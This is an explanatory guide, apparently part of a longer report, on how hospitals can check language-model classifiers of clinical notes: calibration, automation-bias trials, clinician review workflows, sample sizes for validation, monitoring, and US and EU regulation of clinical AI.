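Token probabilities are also easier to correct, because they usually differ from note to note. If a model states a confidence of 95 for nearly every answer, Platt scaling can move that number up or down but can't separate the answers that share it. A hospital with access to token probabilities should therefore use them, even if the stated confidence has a lower ECE before correction.

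Some health-record models estimate risk by simulation. For instance, they generate 100 possible futures for a patient and count how many include a readmission. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) warns that these frequencies come from simulated patterns and may not match real risks. The frequencies need the same check against local outcomes.

### What human review can catch

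Hospitals often plan to have a clinician check the model's output, but that output can mislead clinicians. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

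Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

| | Unchanged recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
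| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These scores cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the physicians' reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with faulty recommendations did worse than they would have alone. A hospital also wouldn't accept a tool that made errors in half the cases, although such frequent errors might have made the physicians more suspicious.

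Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the later ones.

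*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a smaller gap in another field. Clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the decision-support system was right and in 40.0% when it was wrong. Some of that gap may arise because the system failed on cases that were harder for everyone. The clinicians' confidence did not track whether the system was right, so a reviewer's confidence offers little protection against the system's errors.

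All three studies concern diagnosis, which takes more judgement than checking whether a note records diabetes, since a reviewer can often do that by finding one line. Deciding whether a message is urgent or a treatment is wrong is closer to what the physicians in these studies did.

To save time, a hospital may send only low-confidence answers to a clinician, but this misses confident errors like UltraMedical's on specialist terms. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 notes. It gives 800 of them a confidence of at least 90% and gets 40 of those wrong, and it gets 60 of the other 200 wrong. If clinicians read those 200 notes and correct 45 of the errors, 55 errors remain, 40 of them in notes no one has read. Raising the confidence level required to skip review would catch more of these, but clinicians would have to read more notes that the model had classified correctly.

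Referring notes by the model's confidence can also contradict the threshold rule. A clinic with a 4.8% threshold should read a message with an 8% probability of being urgent. If it reviews only answers below 90% confidence, it will leave that message unread, because the model's confidence in "not urgent" is 92%. For rare and serious conditions, a note's corrected probability of being a case is a better basis for referral than the model's confidence in its answer.

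A reviewer should read each note and record an answer before seeing the model's label. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. If the review queue contains only notes that the model flagged, the reviewer already knows the label. The hospital can avoid this by mixing in some notes that the model cleared, which also gives it a regular sample to check for missed cases.

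### A check before use

The hospital first has to define the question precisely, for example by deciding whether "records diabetes" includes gestational diabetes, and draw a random sample of its own recent notes. Two clinicians should label each note without seeing the model's answer, then settle their disagreements. Choosing notes by keyword would produce more cases for less work, but would leave out many that a model is likely to miss.

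The size of the sample depends mostly on how precisely the hospital wants to know sensitivity. For an expected sensitivity s and a 95% margin of error m, the number of true cases needed is about

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / m²

Dividing n by the prevalence gives the number of notes to label:

| Expected sensitivity and margin | True cases | Notes if prevalence is 20% | Notes if prevalence is 5% | Notes if prevalence is 1% |
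|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% ± 10 points | 49 | 245 | 980 | 4,900 |
| 85% ± 5 points | 196 | 980 | 3,920 | 19,600 |
| 95% ± 5 points | 73 | 365 | 1,460 | 7,300 |
| 95% ± 3 points | 203 | 1,015 | 4,060 | 20,300 |

Rare conditions require a lot of labelling. A hospital that can't do that much should accept a wider margin of error and plan for the lower end of the range. If the measured sensitivity is 85% with a margin of 10 points, the hospital should check whether the tool would still be worth using at 75%.

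These notes are only for the final test. The hospital needs other labelled notes to choose the prompt and to correct the probabilities. About a hundred may be enough for choosing the prompt. If the hospital uses the same notes for everything, the results will look better than they should.

A hospital considering a medical-domain model should compare it with its base model on the same notes, using the best prompt for each. The comparison should also include a current general-purpose model and, if there are enough labels, a small trained classifier. It should cover calibration as well as accuracy, because a medical model can be much better calibrated than its base and still be badly calibrated. On one set of exam questions in the *MedJev* study, MedGemma 1.5 4B was right 48% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30, while its base model, Gemma 3 4B, was right 40% of the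 time with an ECE of 0.59.

For each model, the hospital should report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it plans to use, and missed cases and false alarms per 1,000 notes. If the task is to find errors, the hospital can also take a set of notes, change one sentence in each, and calculate the Both-Correct Rate.

A calibration plot should show the most detail around the threshold. With a threshold of 4.8%, predicting 3% when the true rate is 10% puts notes on the wrong side of the threshold, while predicting 80% when the true rate is 70% does not. Each point on the plot needs many notes, because even in a group of 400 with a true rate of 5%, chance alone can produce an observed rate between about 3% and 7%.

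The hospital should then repeat the test with small changes to the prompt, such as reversing the order of the answers, and with every language and type of note that the model will process. If changing the prompt sharply changes the share of flagged notes, the threshold and the correction apply only to the exact wording tested. The hospital can also delete the decisive line from some notes to see whether the answer changes. Stanford HAI recommends a similar audit for models that may rely on administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes, instead of the patient's condition.

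Results for subgroups, such as older patients or those whose notes are in a second language, can reveal problems that don't show in the average, but they are much less precise. With 20 true cases in a subgroup, a measured sensitivity of 85% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so only large differences can be detected. The hospital can make these results more precise by labelling extra notes from the groups it is most concerned about.

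Before clinicians see any flags, the hospital can run the model in the background for a few weeks and compare its answers with what staff did. After that, the hospital can watch for problems by tracking the share of notes the model flags, which requires no labels. If a model normally flags 17.5% of 1,000 notes a week, the weekly share will usually vary by chance between about 15% and 20%. A share outside that range suggests that the patients, the notes or the model have changed.

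Clinicians should keep labelling random samples of both flagged and cleared notes, because the model's accuracy can fall even if its flag rate stays steady. If they check 300 cleared notes and find no missed cases, the true share of missed cases among cleared notes is probably below 1%. In a hospital that clears 10,000 notes a month, that could still mean up to 100 missed cases a month. The hospital should repeat the full check after any change to the prompt, model version or note template.

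### US and EU rules at the end of 2026

In the United States, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Exempt software must work with medical information, not analyse medical images or signals, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions fails the last condition, so a tool that picks out emergencies would probably count as a device. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients also counts as a device. Software that gives a single diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options is not exempt either, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate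 and the software meets the other conditions. In the European Union, software with a medical purpose must already comply with medical device law. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists separately, and to August 2, 2028 for AI covered by product safety laws, including medical device law. The European Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).
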